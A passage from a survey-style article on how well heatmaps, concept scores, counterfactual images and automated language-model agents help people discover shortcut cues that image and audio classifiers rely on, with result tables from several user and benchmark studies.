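| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a hint, people who saw the explanations doubted the spurious model somewhat more, giving it a median rating of 3 instead of 4, but they did not reject it. The median rating was below the middle of the scale only among people who had both the hint and the concept scores.

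These ratings measure discovery only indirectly. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in pilot studies for a different experiment, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 could therefore come from someone who found the cue and didn't mind it, or from someone with a vague doubt about something else.

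Some of these failures should matter less for counterfactuals. A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, but a counterfactual search can add one if it targets the right class and its generator can draw tags. A heatmap can also highlight a tag that doesn't affect the model's prediction, whereas a valid counterfactual that changes only the tag proves that the tag affected the prediction.

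The trouble with the blur probably does apply to counterfactuals. Even if every counterfactual sharpened the background, an auditor might not notice, or might blame the generator. Adebayo and colleagues also tried dividing the images into segments automatically, so that nobody had to choose the concepts. The software gave the tag its own segment in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. A Counterfactual Frequency table has the same weakness, because a cue without its own segment can't get its own row.

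### Is the information there but invisible?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations contain a lot of information about unknown shortcuts, even if people can't see it. They also showed that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a synthetic test, heatmaps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.

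Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue (a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier saw explanations from 70 networks of each kind and learned to tell which kind had produced them. Its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score. Heatmaps for the noise cue scored 0.51, where chance is 0.5.

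| Explanation | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Rendered 3D scenes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the 3D scenes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even when its only inputs were heatmaps of unmarked images from classes unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would help a person notice the shortcut.

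The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The classifier was trained on 70 networks known to rely on the cue it was trained to detect, and an auditor who could train such networks would already suspect that cue. The classifier also doesn't identify the cue. But the result suggests that people overlook much of what explanations contain. Cardozo and colleagues didn't test counterfactuals either, though the invisible pixel changes that flip a prediction are a similar case.

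### Peekies and Stretchies

Sixt and colleagues tested counterfactual images. They invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inward or outward. In the training images, Stretchies with ambiguous legs were more often red, and Peekies with ambiguous legs were more often blue. The blocks also tended to be rounder in Stretchies with unambiguous legs. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

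Because they generated the images, they could change one attribute at a time and measure what the network really used:

| Attribute | Predictions flipped | Score change explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Color | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

R² is the share of the variation in the score changes explained by a straight-line relationship with the attribute. Block shape and bending produced nearly the same number of flips, but rounder blocks tended to push the score in one direction, while bending pushed it either way at random.

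The network was invertible, meaning that it turned each picture into a list of features φ(x) that could be turned back into the same picture. Its score was a weighted sum of these features, with weights w, so a counterfactual needed only one step:

x′ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw)

The number α sets how far the score moves. The pictures were made without a separate generator, so a second model's biases couldn't affect them.

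Sixt and colleagues kept the answers of 192 of the 240 people in the main study. Each person saw rows of counterfactuals, automatically discovered concepts, or a plain grid of 50 images sorted by the network's score. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Shown | People | Overall | Legs | Color | Background | Block shape | Posture |
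|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 90.3 | 71.0 |
| Sorted grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 95.8 | 93.0 | 70.4 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid, which takes almost no effort to make. They did help people find color, the planted cue that was hardest to find in the grid, but they also led more people to conclude wrongly that the background mattered. The counterfactuals changed the background by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for color. Twenty-one people noticed the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues hadn't registered the comparisons for single attributes in advance, but the differences for legs, color and background remained significant after correction for multiple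 tests.

The written answers suggest why color was hard to find. Many people expected every image to fit a rule, so they dismissed color after seeing a single blue Stretchy. People who thought in terms of tendencies did better. Counting changes over many images might therefore help, since a count shows a tendency directly.

Even this study didn't test whether people can find a shortcut unprompted. Participants were asked "How relevant is color?", which suggested that color might matter, and guessing would have been right half the time. Someone who is asked "What does this network rely on?" about real photographs might never think of color. The later user study in *DEXTER* (2025) didn't test unprompted discovery either. Its 100 participants judged how well generated images matched what a classifier attended to, and the images were not counterfactuals.

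### Finding the railway tracks

Bender and colleagues came closer to open discovery in October 2026 with a ranking version of DiDAE, their fast method for editing one feature of a picture at a time. They applied it to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars and had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The features came from an existing dictionary of 6,144, which a sparse autoencoder had learned without labels. The ranking works as follows:

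1. Fit a formula that predicts the classifier's score from as few dictionary features as possible, and keep those features as candidates.
2. For each photograph, choose one candidate to edit. Continue only if the formula predicts a flip.
3. Generate the edited picture and run the real classifier on it.
4. If the prediction flips, encode the edited picture again to check that the feature moved in the intended direction. Only then count the flip.
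5. Rank the features by their counted flips.

"Bin" came first, then "tracks" with 40 flips, then "graffiti". Earlier researchers had reported graffiti as a false cue for freight cars, but had not reported tracks. Bender and colleagues also tried picking the feature that dominated the photographs, which is a common way to use such dictionaries. This gave them "trains", which doesn't help distinguish two kinds of railway car.

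Steps 3 and 4 matter a great deal. In a second test, with a planted water jet as the cue for fireboats, a feature named "hertfordshire" had 309 predicted flips, but only 4 were confirmed. The water jet ranked first, with 92 of its 444 predicted flips confirmed.

Nobody had to suspect the tracks beforehand, but a person still had to interpret the edits. The automatic names were misleading. The edit named "bin" changed the body of the car, and "tracks" referred to a view straight down the line, often with no car in sight. The first author compared pictures from before and after each edit and decided which features were shortcuts. This is reasonable, but the first author knew the method and what it was meant to find. Bender and colleagues list a blinded study with unselected counterfactuals as future work.

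The shortcut also seems to do little harm. The classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting it raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, but one photograph in either group shifts the average by about that much or more. The edits often rebuilt the whole scene, so pasting rails into real photographs would better test whether the tracks themselves matter.

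### Handing the inspection to a language model

The search for cues can also be automated. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave a language model tools to find a classifier's highest-scoring images, edit them and generate new ones. The agent proposes a cue and tests it, then generates one set of images with the cue and one without. If the scores don't differ as expected, it revises the proposal. In one run it first proposed that a classifier recognized teddy bears in educational settings, but the results then pointed to children playing with the bears.

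The agent reported that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by the classroom, and that the object detector YOLOv8 uses crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues say nobody had reported these dependencies before. But the final check compares different generated pictures, and those with classrooms may differ from those without in more than the room. Adding and removing a crosswalk around the same pedestrian would be more convincing. An agent like this may also be better at proposing cues people would think of, such as a classroom, than at proposing a faint trace left by a scanner.

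Language models with vision can also judge finished counterfactuals, but existing judges mostly don't assess whether a counterfactual reveals a shortcut. Qiao and colleagues had one score images on four criteria and averaged the results. One criterion was partly about whether the changed regions were causally relevant, so a counterfactual that removed only a watermark could lose points even if it revealed a shortcut.

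*Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses a model to describe each frame before and after an edit, leaving out the attributes that were supposed to change, and then measures how similar the descriptions are. An auditor could use the same method to look for unexpected changes. But if neither description mentions a small mark in the corner, the comparison won't show whether the edit removed it.

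*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a judge to score, from 1 to 5, how well a model's answer and explanation fit an edited image. The edits are based on visual features in the model's original explanation, so the test does not cover cues missing from that explanation.

### Laughter, speech and a "continuous sound"

The most complete attempt to name unknown cues automatically is *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (2026). Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. They silenced or masked short segments to find which mattered most to the classifier, and kept the top 10%. Six audio-language models then described the audio that remained. For each of the six, a language model read the descriptions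 of 30 clips per class and listed five recurring concepts. The final list included only concepts found in at least three of the six sets.

The table shows each classifier's score on clips with and without their sound. The score is the average of the share of target clips recognized and the share of other clips correctly rejected.

| Sound and companion | Score with / without companion | Concepts named |
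|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 / 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 / 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 / 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 / 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 / 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The first four classifiers had learned the shortcut, since their scores fell significantly without the companion. The procedure clearly named three of the four cues but described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". One of the six models had correctly named the wind, but the vote removed its answer. Voting protects against invented sounds, but it also discards correct answers that only the best model gives.

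These explanations come from masking, not from a search for the smallest change, but the naming step would work equally well on descriptions of counterfactuals. Counterfactuals could also help with a weakness of that step, which is that it can name sounds the classifier doesn't use. If people laugh while they applaud, a segment that the classifier uses for its applause also contains laughter, and the models will mention both. The dog classifier's list contains no clock, which is some reassurance, but it is the only control of this kind. Removing only the laughter and rerunning the classifier would show whether the classifier uses it.

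Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the companion sound never appeared on the list of a classifier that hadn't learned it. An auditor who didn't know the companion sound would have a harder time. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the list was beep, applause, crowd noise and explosion, and more models identified beep than applause. The explosion was probably mislabeled applause, the beep may have been music cut off abruptly, and crowd noise was common in the clips. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that such concepts can reveal further shortcuts, but they didn't test whether the classifier relied on these concepts.

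Somebody therefore has to listen to the clips, work out what each name refers to, choose which cues to test and decide whether a confirmed cue belongs to the task. Laughter is clearly not applause, but other cases are less obvious. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) presents an automatic method for describing in words which changes to a scene would change whether a classifier labels a photograph private. If removing a bed changes the label from "private" to "public", people will disagree about whether the bed is a shortcut or a good reason for the label.
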